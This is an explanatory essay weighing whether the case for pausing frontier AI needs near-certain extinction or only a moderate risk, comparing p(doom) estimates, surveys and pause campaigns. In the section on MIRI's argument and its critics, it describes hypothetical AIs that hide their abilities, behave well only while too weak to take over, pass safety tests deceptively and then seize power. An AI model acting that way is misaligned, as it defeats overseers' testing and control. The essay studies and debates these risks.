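# Whether the case for pausing AI needs near-certain doom or only a moderate risk

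## Pause campaigns and the meaning of a doom estimate

Several campaign groups want governments to pause AI development by stopping companies from training systems more capable than today's. Existing systems would stay in use, and campaigners usually want an international treaty to enforce the pause. They disagree about why the world needs one. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, a CNN wire story from September 2026, that he expects superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at practically every intellectual task) to end with "literally everyone on the planet dying". By contrast, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, wrote in *Cutting AI Safety Down to Size* (2024) that a 5% chance of extinction or catastrophe is "more than enough" reason to try to get AI paused.

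Soares makes the near-certainty case for a pause, that extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with present methods. Elmore makes the moderate-risk case, that a probability of roughly 5 to 20% is enough. The two are compatible, since someone who thinks extinction almost certain can also think that a one-in-twenty chance would have justified a halt. The dispute is mostly about which argument the case for a pause needs, and so which one campaigners should put to the public.

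### The organisations

Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and the group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Maxime Fournes is now chief executive of the global organisation, which has national chapters in countries including Canada and Kenya. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its members want to pause frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, until developers can prove it safe and the public has democratic control over it.

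PauseAI US is a separate organisation, and Holly Elmore is its founder and executive director. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, she says PauseAI US wants an international treaty that would pause frontier development until representative oversight is in place and further work can proceed safely.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started StopAI in 2024. Both had been involved in PauseAI. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Elmore as saying she "kicked them out" because they wanted illegal civil disobedience. Morgan (2026) reported for UnHerd that StopAI seeks a permanent international ban on superintelligence and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Neither founder is still a member, and by April 2026 five people shared the leadership.

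ControlAI campaigns to ban the development of superintelligence and to restrict the capabilities that would let anyone build it. In *Extinction from AI*, a page for the general public, the group says that the word "extinction" is no exaggeration and that experts use it to mean the death of everyone on Earth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) before the pause campaigns began. Its researchers worked for years on alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since written *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title summarizes the near-certainty case.

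### What p(doom) measures

People in the field summarise their views on this danger as a single number, p(doom), which is a person's estimated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people who give a figure mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* also allows for a new biological weapon that kills a large part of the population, a cyberattack that brings down society, or a nuclear war that AI sets off.

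*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates collapse from extinction because people live scattered across the globe and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. A process that wrecked every major institution would still need another way to kill the survivors. A person could therefore think collapse fairly likely and extinction very unlikely, and report either probability as p(doom).

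The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* illustrates how much a risk estimate depends on the event chosen. It reports forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the institute's recurring survey. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least one event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the median forecast for 2050 was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

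The meaning of an estimate also depends on its deadline. Assuming rapid progress, the same experts put the chance of that larger catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so a headline could accurately give their view as either 1% or 10%. Many estimates have no deadline, and others have one that gets lost or changed in reporting. During the public alarm of September 2026, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, gave a figure above 10%, meaning within the next ten years. The body of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports this correctly, but the summary above the article gives the period as "this decade", which would end about six years sooner.

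Some evidence suggests that wording matters less than one would expect. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about extinction risk using four versions of the question, which differed in wording and time frame. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth. In its *FAQ*, AI Impacts treats this as a sign that the finding is robust. It may be, but a risk over all future time cannot be smaller than the same risk over a hundred years, and should usually be larger. If respondents give 5% for both, they may be reporting a general level of worry rather than calculating the chance of a particular event by a particular date.

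### Conditional and overall risk

A third ambiguity bears directly on the case for a pause. An estimate may assume that someone builds superintelligence, or it may also count the chance that nobody does. The first is the conditional risk and the second the overall risk. If we set aside catastrophes from weaker AI, a simple product connects them:

overall risk = chance that someone builds it × conditional risk

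Suppose a campaigner thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds superintelligence, and a 90% chance that it would kill everyone if built. Her overall estimate of the risk is 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. Another person may be sure that superintelligence is coming but think humanity is slightly more likely than not to survive it. His overall estimate could also be 45%. The two could therefore give the same p(doom), though only she holds something close to the near-certainty case.

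Meindertsma's entry on PauseAI's own list shows the same thing in practice. A note beside his name reads, "the remaining 60% consists largely of 'we can pause'". His p(doom) is therefore 40%, but most of the other 60% depends on his own campaign succeeding. The note does not break down the 60% further. If 45 points were for a pause, his chance of no pause would be 55%, and all 40 points of catastrophe would fall within that 55%. His estimate for a world without a pause would then be 40 ÷ 55, or about 73%.

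That last quantity, the probability of catastrophe if no pause takes place, is the baseline risk, and it is the one to use when judging what a pause would achieve. It can be lower than the conditional risk, since superintelligence might fail to arrive for reasons unrelated to policy. The campaigner with the 45% estimate gives even odds that superintelligence won't be built. If she does so only because a treaty might prevent it, her baseline risk is 90%. If she does so only because the technology might stall by itself, her baseline risk is 45%, and a pause would prevent half as much risk.

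Low estimates can also rest on an unstated assumption that governments will intervene. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity because they expected earlier, smaller disasters to push governments to adopt protective rules. A forecaster who reasons this way is predicting intervention, so it would be odd to cite the low estimate as proof that intervention is unnecessary. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* made a similar point, arguing that some of the optimistic forecasts must already assume a ban or tight regulation.

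A few people state the condition attached to their estimate. David Krueger, a computer scientist who now runs the campaign group Evitable, considers human extinction "more likely than not" unless governments change course, according to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Organisers of a public event at Harvard tried to include the condition by adding the word "unimpeded" to an AI Impacts question. The audience's median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists the added word as one possible cause of the gap. The others are an audience that had chosen to attend, a different answer format and more than two years of AI progress, so it is unclear how much of the gap the condition explains.

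### Current estimates

The table gives recent figures for people and groups whom campaigners often cite. Its last column matters as much as the second.

| Who | Estimate | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | In Axios, September 2026 | Existential catastrophe; no deadline |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of MIRI | No number; "everyone dies" | Book title, 2025 | Extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence |
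| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate and AI pioneer | 10–20% | In Axios, September 2026 | p(doom), with no outcome or deadline specified |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | In Axios, September 2026 | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization"; no deadline |
| Machine-learning researchers | Median 10%, mean 18% | Survey of December 2024, results out in September 2026 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment |
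| AI experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel | Median 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) | May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 |
| Superforecasters | Median about 2% | 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 |

Axios repeats the figures for Yampolskiy, Hinton and Amodei without dating the original remarks, some of which may be years old. Hinton has also given other answers, including "kinda 50-50" on a good outcome for humanity, according to PauseAI's list. He told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, agrees that every figure is a guess, but considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

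In surveys, at least, many people answer the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The newer round had 1,489 answers, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to the Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (SMARTmania).

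The newer survey is weak evidence that researchers' fear has doubled, because the mean hardly moved and one of the 2023 wordings had already produced a median of 10%. Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied to the newer survey, and they may be more or less worried than their colleagues. Respondents also disagree widely. Hanania reports that, in what appears to be the same survey, a quarter of them put the risk at 1% or lower and another quarter put it at 25% or higher. He concludes that the field is too divided to offer an outsider a consensus to rely on.

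In 2023 half the respondents answered 5% or less, but a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to about 16%. A campaigner who says "researchers put the risk at 16%" and a critic who says "the typical researcher puts it at 5%" are both correctly describing the same answers, because the first is using the mean and the second the median.

Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accurate prediction, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Their figure in the table comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts debated long-term dangers. The experts' estimate for the same AI catastrophe was 12%, about six times as high. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally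 accurate overall. Neither group has therefore shown an advantage that would justify setting the other's estimate aside. Even if one had, accuracy over three years may not predict accuracy over eighty.

### Belief, threshold and message

Even a well-defined estimate does not show whether the person who holds it wants a pause. Arguments about p(doom) often conflate a person's estimate of the risk, the level of risk above which they would support a pause (the action threshold), and the figure or slogan they use in public.

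Elmore is a good example because all three are on record and they differ. Her threshold is 5%, which by itself might suggest that she considers the danger small. Her own estimate is far higher, and she thinks that differences above the threshold generally do not affect what anyone should do. In a 2024 documentary, as the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt pointed out to Goldman, Elmore holds up a sign that reads "Humanity can't survive smarter-than-human AI". A viewer who saw only the sign would place her in the near-certainty camp.

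Amodei's estimate is at least double Elmore's threshold, yet he runs a company that builds frontier AI systems. He may set his own threshold higher, or doubt that a pause would reduce the risk. Whatever the reason, campaigners cannot treat a high estimate from an industry leader as support for a pause.

Campaigners can also cite a lower risk in public than the one they believe. PauseAI's *FAQ* asks readers to imagine a test flight on a plane that its engineers give a 14% chance of crashing. The 14% is the mean from a survey of AI researchers. The same passage gives their median, 5%, but not Meindertsma's own estimate of 40%. The comparison works for readers who have no opinion about AI, because they need only accept the researchers' number and agree that nobody should board such a plane. StopAI, by contrast, used a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". Matthew Hall, whom members elected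 as leader in late 2025, has since begun to move the group away from talking only about extinction, because he thought that people who become too scared "just kind of shut down". He gave no sign of having revised his view of the danger.

The definition of doom can also shift between a person's estimate and the campaign message that quotes it. ControlAI defines extinction as the death of everyone, and later on the same page quotes Amodei's 10 to 25%. In the quoted sentence, Amodei is talking about something going badly wrong for civilisation, which people could survive. His estimate of the chance of extinction in ControlAI's sense might be anywhere from close to zero to 25%.

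## The case for basing a pause on near-certain extinction

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign it and explained why in TIME. He wrote that six months would be better than nothing, but that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, and called this "the obvious thing that would happen". He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs.

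Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the same case at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title is a claim about conditional risk, since it leaves open whether anyone will build superintelligence. MIRI's research leaders have also estimated the baseline risk, putting the chance of extinction "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

### The argument for extinction by default

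The fullest short version is MIRI's *The Problem*. For the purposes of a pause, the argument comes down to five steps.

1. AI progress will not stop at human ability. Computers have usually gone far beyond people soon after they could do a task at all. In the board game Go, programs went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently, because nothing can complete long and difficult projects without doing so. This requires no feelings or consciousness. The chess program Stockfish changes its tactics whenever an opponent blocks them, but it always plays to win.
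3. Present methods will not give a superintelligence the goals its makers intend. Developers do not write a modern AI's goals. They adjust a vast network of numbers until the system behaves well, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but gave them a taste for sugar and fat that no longer serves that end in a world of junk food.
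4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have both a reason to kill everyone and the ability to do it. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and with nobody around who could switch the system off or build a rival to it.
5. Developers will not get a second try. Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive this one. Tests on weaker systems are a poor substitute, because an AI that cannot yet take over may behave well simply because it has no better option.

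The argument applies to present methods, and people might still learn to build superintelligence safely one day. Yudkowsky guessed that this could take at least thirty years or so, half the time the field needed to reach GPT-4. MIRI thinks it might take several generations of researchers. It also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would work, because too few people could tell a real solution from a fatal one. MIRI therefore asks for a long halt rather than just more money for alignment research.

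Greg Colbourn reached a similar figure with a different argument in a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years and put the chance of doom, if it arrived, at about 90%. Colbourn listed four unsolved problems: choosing the right goal for an AI, getting the AI to adopt it, preventing people from misusing it, and preventing disastrous conflict where there are many AIs. Leaving any one unsolved could be fatal, so humanity has to solve all four. If each independently had a 50% chance of being solved in time, the chance of solving all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Colbourn attributed nearly all of his remaining 10% chance of avoiding doom to exotic possibilities, such as our living in a simulation.

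### The impossibility argument

StopAI has made a different argument from MIRI's, though the two are easy to confuse. In October 2024, when the group announced that it would barricade OpenAI's office, it put the probability that AGI causes human extinction at more than 99%. It argued that nobody can prove, by experiment or mathematics, that an AGI will never want something that leads to our extinction.

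That reason does not support the number. Nobody can prove that a new medicine will never kill a patient, but that doesn't make it 99% likely to do so. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), a StopAI organiser called the inference "a reasoning leap" and gave a longer argument to support it. The organiser argues that an AGI would consist of hardware and code, which can work well in conditions that would kill people, such as extreme temperatures. Components that get copied more often would become more common, so over time the whole system would drift towards serving its components' needs, whatever its designers wanted. The organiser claims that no control mechanism could catch every such change, so the risk of extinction passes 99% over a long enough period.

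The final step is correct only if better control could never keep pushing the risk down. With a constant 1% chance of a fatal failure each year, humanity's chance of survival would drop to about 1% after 460 years. But if the yearly chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk would stay below 2% forever. The organiser relies on another researcher's work to argue that the risk could not keep falling like this. In a discussion of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong, the organiser denied ever claiming a mathematical proof and described the researcher's work as reasoning in formal notation.

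The two arguments support halts of different lengths. Under MIRI's argument, a pause can end once researchers know how to align a superintelligence, and MIRI has written that never building one would be tragic. On the impossibility argument, no amount of research would solve the control problem, so StopAI demands a permanent ban and wants the officials who enforce it to believe that the problem can't be solved.

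The organiser also makes a simpler, precautionary argument that nobody should build AGI unless someone can show that the long-term risk is below some tiny threshold. This argument does not require a 99% risk, or any estimate of the risk. It is closer to the moderate-risk case, although StopAI published it to support a claim of near-certain extinction.

### What near-certainty adds to the case for a pause

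If extinction is almost certain, there is very little prospect of superintelligence bringing the benefits people hope for, which could be enormous. SE Gyges, in *Against Doom & Pause AI* (2026), quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply to the book's title, that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since age and disease kill everyone already. Someone with a fatal illness might reasonably accept a 10% risk of disaster for a good chance of a cure, but would have no reason to accept a 95% risk if they could expect to live even a few more years without the technology. Colbourn likewise answers the hope of a technological paradise by writing that a halt would not take away a ladder to heaven, because no such ladder exists at present.

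Near-certainty also affects whether countries have a reason to race. A government that puts the risk at 10% may reason that its rival will build superintelligence anyway, so it will face the danger whatever it does and would rather win. MIRI replies that superintelligence is a "global suicide bomb", which kills its developer along with everyone else. A government that believes this sees nothing to gain by winning, so it has no motive to cheat on a treaty. But this argument only persuades governments that share the belief. Even one leader who thinks the risk is 10% still has a reason to race, and the others would have to find a way to stop him.

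The more likely extinction is, the more force a government can justify to prevent it. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war. In a later addendum, he said that he was not proposing the first use of nuclear weapons, and that he had been frank about how much force might be needed so that honest critics could argue it was too much. LessWrong readers discussing the article under *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* disagreed about whether it was. One thought almost everybody would find the proposals deranged at a risk of about 1% and accept them at 50%. Another objected that 1% of 8 billion people is already 80 million, though the two readers would have had little to disagree about at a risk above 90%.

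Another of MIRI's reasons is honesty. Its 2024 communications strategy explained why it ignores advice to be more diplomatic. MIRI said that many people at other organisations privately agree with it but give the public a weaker version. It also thinks that audiences can tell when they are being manipulated. Above all, it believes that a worldwide shutdown is too large a demand to win through ordinary political compromise. It expects politicians to pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned systems smarter than humans would kill everyone, including the politicians' own children.

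MIRI's strategy combines a duty with a prediction. The duty is to say what you believe, so a campaigner who puts the risk at 15% should say 15%. It gives her no reason to adopt MIRI's estimate or rest her case on it. The prediction is that only MIRI's full message will produce strong laws, and the strategy offers no evidence for this. MIRI also makes one request that requires less of its audience. It wants governments to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development later, and it hopes for wider support for this because a switch would also be useful in smaller accidents.

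### Critics who accept a serious risk

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the book's critics, shares much of Yudkowsky and Soares's worry. He thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, and gave 1 to 40% as an example range. In his review, he complained that they pass over the period he considers decisive, when AIs around or slightly above human level could help researchers align the next generation, which could then help align the one after it. If so, nobody would have to align a vastly superior intelligence in one step. He favours pursuing many technical and political measures at once, including ways to slow AI progress when it is fastest, and he fears people will neglect them if they come to see a ban as the only hope.

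Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that present alignment work has some relevance but is far from sufficient. He said extra time would help about as much as giving alchemists ten years to make gold instead of the one they expected. In his view, MacAskill's optimism requires several things to hold. Researchers must be able to solve alignment with the help of AIs too weak to be dangerous. Progress must stay gradual even after AIs start doing AI research. The most careful companies must make no serious mistake, and the least careful must also behave responsibly or be stopped by the others. Bensinger thought it hard to be more than 90% confident that all of this would hold, so he saw at least a one-in-ten chance of ruin.

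MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misread him, since he did want governments to act. He also pointed out that the book claims a much higher chance of ruin than 10%. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all present work will fall short, even with help from AIs and extra time, and that only a global moratorium makes any difference. Bensinger's reply gave good reasons to doubt that things will go well, but those reasons support a risk of 10% or more, and the book's argument requires a risk close to 100%.

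In an essay, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argued that the book was overconfident. He named five ways humanity might escape extinction or permanent loss of control, and estimated the chance of each, assuming the others had failed.

| Way of escape | Chance that it works | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces an AI that is safe enough | 70% | 30% |
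| Researchers solve alignment with more sophisticated methods | 70% | 30% |
| A near-disaster leads people to shut the AI down | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 80% |

Catastrophe requires every one of them to fail:

0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6%

He added that even a pessimist should hesitate. If each of the five had a 90% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail would be only 59%.

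Multiplying the numbers is valid if each was estimated on the assumption that the other escapes had failed, as he says his were. The usual answer is that this is hard to do, because one cause can defeat several escapes at once. Suppose ordinary training fails because it produces an AI that behaves well only while it is too weak to win. The same AI might also pass the tests that more sophisticated methods depend on, and would be careful not to cause a near-disaster. MIRI predicts that a hostile superintelligence would hide its abilities until it could strike decisively. Bentham's Bulldog replies that weaker AIs would come first and make visible mistakes. He argues that a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would lead governments to shut AI down, much as Chernobyl turned countries against nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares are less hopeful, and point out that Covid did not lead to stricter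 safety rules for laboratories.

If more sophisticated methods and a shutdown each had only a 20% chance of working once ordinary training had failed, rather than the higher chances he gives them, the total would be 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 14%. This is more than five times his estimate but still far from certainty. Even if the last three escapes were sure to fail, the total could not exceed 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, as long as ordinary training had a 70% chance of producing a safe AI. To reach 90%, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that ordinary training will almost certainly fail, which is the third step of their argument.

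Bentham's Bulldog thinks that their main support for that step, the comparison with evolution, is weak. Evolution selected animals for having offspring, never for caring about having them, and it could not adjust in advance for contraception. Developers can train an AI directly on the behaviour they want, in a wide range of situations, and can penalise any attempt to seize power. Bensinger replies that the book's argument does not depend on the comparison. He argues that rewarding success tends to produce a mind with many competing drives that happen to balance in training, and that present systems show signs of this. MIRI adds that no test can reproduce the situation that matters, in which an AI has a real chance to take over. If MIRI is right, good behaviour so far is weak evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. But it is hard to see how the same lack of evidence could justify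 more than 90% confidence that training will fail.

A commenter on MIRI's communications strategy, who put the risk of extinction below 20%, objected that MIRI rarely predicts anything that would happen before extinction. Another replied that scientists can forecast the climate in 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. A third pointed out that climate scientists also forecast 2040 and 2070, so people can check their models along the way. Having few predictions that can be checked early is a fair reason to hold MIRI's estimate less firmly, but it is not evidence that superintelligence would be safe.

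The 2.6% estimate includes, as the fourth way of escape, the chance that governments shut AI down after a near-disaster. Without that shutdown, the remaining numbers give 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 6.5%, which is above the 5% that Holly Elmore considers more than enough. Even with his estimate of 2.6%, Bentham's Bulldog calls the situation dire and compares it to riding in a car driven by a ten-year-old. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, conceded at the top of his response to the essay that its author "gets the most important part right".

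### Rejecting the pause by denying doom

When campaigners base the case for a pause on near-certain doom, a critic can appear to refute it without discussing any lower level of risk. SE Gyges begins an essay with the argument that sufficiently advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone, and that the only rational response is therefore to ban it for a long time or forever. Gyges rejects the premise, arguing that AI is roughly a normal science, dangerous in the way that physics and biology are "but perhaps more so", and then declares that the conclusion "is also wrong".

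Showing that extinction is not nearly certain does not show that a pause is unjustified. Suppose a doctor tells a heavy smoker that he is certain to get lung cancer and should therefore quit. The doctor is wrong, because most smokers never get it, but the advice is still good. An argument with a false premise fails to support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true for another reason. Inferring that the conclusion is false is a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent. Rejecting near-certainty therefore leaves open whether a 10% chance of extinction would justify a pause.

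Gyges has a better case against the claim that a ban is the *only* rational response, since a lower risk leaves more room for alternatives. Gyges argues that campaigns for a ban hinder measures that might work better, such as safety evaluations and release criteria. This is a real objection to a pause at any level of risk, but it requires comparing what each policy would achieve.

Gyges's evidence against near-certainty is of mixed quality. Gyges says language models can now understand what people mean and want, which no computer could do ten years ago. MIRI would reply that an AI can give its makers' preferred answers in an ethics test without sharing their values. Gyges also argues that modern AI needs too much electricity for a system to secretly improve itself to superintelligence in somebody's basement. This counts against an older picture of the danger, but the book's argument does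 not depend on that scenario, because in its disaster story AI progress stalls at around human level and people still lose control.

A campaigner can avoid the problem by saying that near-certainty would be sufficient for a pause but is not necessary. People close to MIRI have nearly agreed. In an exchange with Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, Bensinger said that MIRI cares far more about whether people see the need for a possible halt than about whether they put the risk at 20 to 50% or higher. Shlegeris agreed that such weaker claims are the ones that matter for decisions, but objected that the book had put a much stronger claim at its centre and failed to justify it. Colbourn's post also has an argument for readers with a low p(doom). He writes that a 10% risk is equivalent to about a billion expected deaths, and that nobody should impose it on the world without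 a democratic mandate.

A very high p(doom) is not always enough to make the case for a pause. In *Press Play To Continue*, which Gyges quotes, the policy writer Leicht argues that campaigns for a pause would probably fail and leave AI politics worse off, even if the campaigners are right about the danger. Colbourn had claimed that people who oppose a halt either expect AGI to be far off or have a low p(doom). Evan Hubinger, the first to reply, put his own p(doom) at around 80% and took short timelines seriously, but considered a global stop unworkable. He preferred laws that would let companies continue only while they met strict safety tests. He was not very worried about current models or the next generation, but he was worried about the generation after that. Colbourn answered that two generations might take only two years, and asked why anyone would want to leave so little margin.

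## The case that a moderate risk is enough

Holly Elmore first asks how much risk would justify a pause, then how much risk there is. In a November 2024 post, she argued for a "pretty low" threshold, said 5% was more than enough, and wrote that differences above the threshold "generally aren't action-relevant". On her view, someone who puts the risk at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% should both want a pause, so they can campaign for one without first settling who is right.

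Elmore's wording does not make 5% a minimum, because if 5% is more than enough, a somewhat lower risk might also be enough. The 10% figure came from Gus Docker, who hosted the Future of Life Institute's February 2024 podcast *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*. He said that a 10% risk was enough to motivate a lot of effort. Elmore replied that she felt the same, but they were discussing effort in general, not the level of risk at which to halt AI. She gave no percentage threshold for a pause in WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), an interview that PBS carries online.

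### Elmore's own estimates

Elmore has always estimated the danger to be far above her threshold. In 2023 she gave a 20–40% chance to the worst outcomes, in which she included extinction, the collapse of society and futures of extreme suffering. She gave another 40–50% to very bad but less final outcomes, such as mass unemployment or AI-enabled authoritarianism. By November 2024 she had raised her estimate for the worst outcomes to "more like 60% by my feels". She attributed the rise partly to advances in AI and politics, but mainly to having felt scared and powerless every day since she took up the subject.

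That rise is a good argument for a low threshold. A campaigner who needed the risk to exceed 50% would have switched from opposing a pause to supporting one in about a year, largely because the work had frightened her. With a threshold of 5%, the same change of mood would not affect whether she should support a pause.

Elmore gave her most recent estimate in mid-2026 on Liron Shapira's interview show Doom Debates, in the episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She said she didn't really think in these terms, then put her p(doom) at 50 to 60%. She called the present risk "intolerable" and said this did not depend on disaster being more likely than not. She also said that a very bad result was "almost guaranteed" if anyone attempted to build superintelligence now.

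The second remark is about the risk if someone tries to build superintelligence, while her 50 to 60% also seems to allow for the chance that no one tries. She gave 15 to 20% to humanity getting lucky, which leaves 20 to 35% for everything else, presumably including a successful pause. A "very bad" result need not be extinction, so her claim differs from Yudkowsky's. But her view of what would happen if superintelligence were built is much closer to MIRI's than to that of someone who thinks it has a 90% chance of going well. She uses a moderate figure because she thinks it is enough to justify a pause, and because people who reject her own estimate may still accept it.

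Many people already put the risk at or above Elmore's 5% threshold. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Elon Musk has put it as high as 20%, and the median AI researcher in the newer survey gave 10%. The superforecasters' 2% is below the threshold, though, as is the median of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel if AI progress is slow. Someone who trusts those lower forecasts needs a threshold below 5%, or a different argument, to support a pause.

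Campaigners can also overstate moderate estimates of the risk. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, a call to join demonstrations in several countries, described the destruction of humanity as "likely", citing average estimates that ranged from 14% to 40%. An outcome with a 14% chance is unlikely, but these estimates still gave the organisers a reason to protest.

### Consent and the burden of proof

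People accept risks for themselves that they would not let a stranger impose on them. Elmore told the Future of Life Institute podcast that the heads of AI companies are more willing to take risks than most people. Some of them may also expect such vast benefits that almost any risk seems worth taking. She thinks most of the public would refuse the gamble if they understood it. She said she would feel much better about going ahead if humanity first explored the ways to make AI safe and then chose, in a truly representative vote, to take the remaining risk.

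The argument from consent does not establish how much risk is too much. Every power station and motorway endangers somebody who never agreed to it, and no government could wait for everyone to agree. A campaigner who relies on consent must therefore either ask for a collective decision, as Elmore does, or specify a level of risk low enough to impose without asking anyone. Elmore told Shapira that 60 to 80% of the American public supports PauseAI US's positions, depending on the question. Such polls suggest how a vote might go, but respondents have rarely thought through what they would give up.

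A pause also binds people who have not agreed to it. Elmore said that more than one person had told her they opposed a pause because they didn't want to die before advanced AI could cure death. She found this hard to sympathise with, and compared it to building "a shoddy rocket that explodes" to get somewhere sooner. A vote would settle who has the right to decide, but people who had hoped for a cure would still be worse off if they missed it because of the pause.

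Elmore's other main argument is that whoever builds a dangerous technology should have to show the people it could harm that it is safe. She thinks AI safety advocates have taken on the companies' burden of proof because they have got used to being underdogs. Campaigners, in her view, do not owe the companies a list of conditions for starting again. PauseAI US stated the rule in its website headline, quoted in London Futurists' *What's your p(Pause)?*: "Don't build powerful AI systems until we know how to keep them safe."

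The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how large the risk is. A company that must first prove its product safe would then have to pause, while one that may build whatever nobody has proved dangerous could continue. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger publicly warned that Anthropic, his own employer, still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to Axios. Anthropic could carry on despite this worrying admission if others had to prove the danger. But if Anthropic had to prove safety, the lack of a plan would be reason enough to stop, whether the risk is 5% or 50%.

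It is much less clear how a company could meet the burden. A drug company can test a new medicine on volunteers, but a trial of superintelligence might put everyone in danger. Docker raised a milder version of this problem when he asked whether safety research needs access to the most advanced models. Elmore answered that if researchers have to build such systems to find out whether they are safe, that may already show they are too dangerous to build. She repeated a comparison with clearing a minefield by taking a step, noticing that nothing has exploded, and taking another. She also has little faith in companies' tests of their models, which she described as "just asking the model stuff".

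A critic could fairly say that if no test is good enough, the burden of proof amounts to a permanent ban. Elmore accepts that superintelligence may never be safe enough. But on WXXI she described a standard that could in principle be met: a scientific consensus that the next step is safe, and democratic agreement to take it.

### The plane and the regulators

PauseAI's comparison with a plane that has a 14% chance of crashing makes both arguments easy to follow. It doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Evan Dawson, who interviewed Elmore for WXXI, used 2%, which he attributed to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Dawson said he would not board a plane with a one-in-fifty chance of crashing, and that most people wouldn't put their children on a school bus with the same odds of going off a cliff. PauseAI also reports a survey of AI safety researchers whose estimates ran from 2% to 97%, with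 an average of 30%. It warns that safety researchers may have entered the field because they were worried, and other AI researchers because they were hopeful, but by the plane comparison the risk is too high whichever group a reader trusts.

Aviation regulators would ground PauseAI's imaginary plane at a far lower risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, Advisory Circular 25.1309, says that a failure which would destroy an airliner should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. The standard assumes roughly a hundred such possible failures, so the total probability is about one in ten million per hour. That is one in a million on a ten-hour flight, which makes PauseAI's plane 140,000 times as dangerous.

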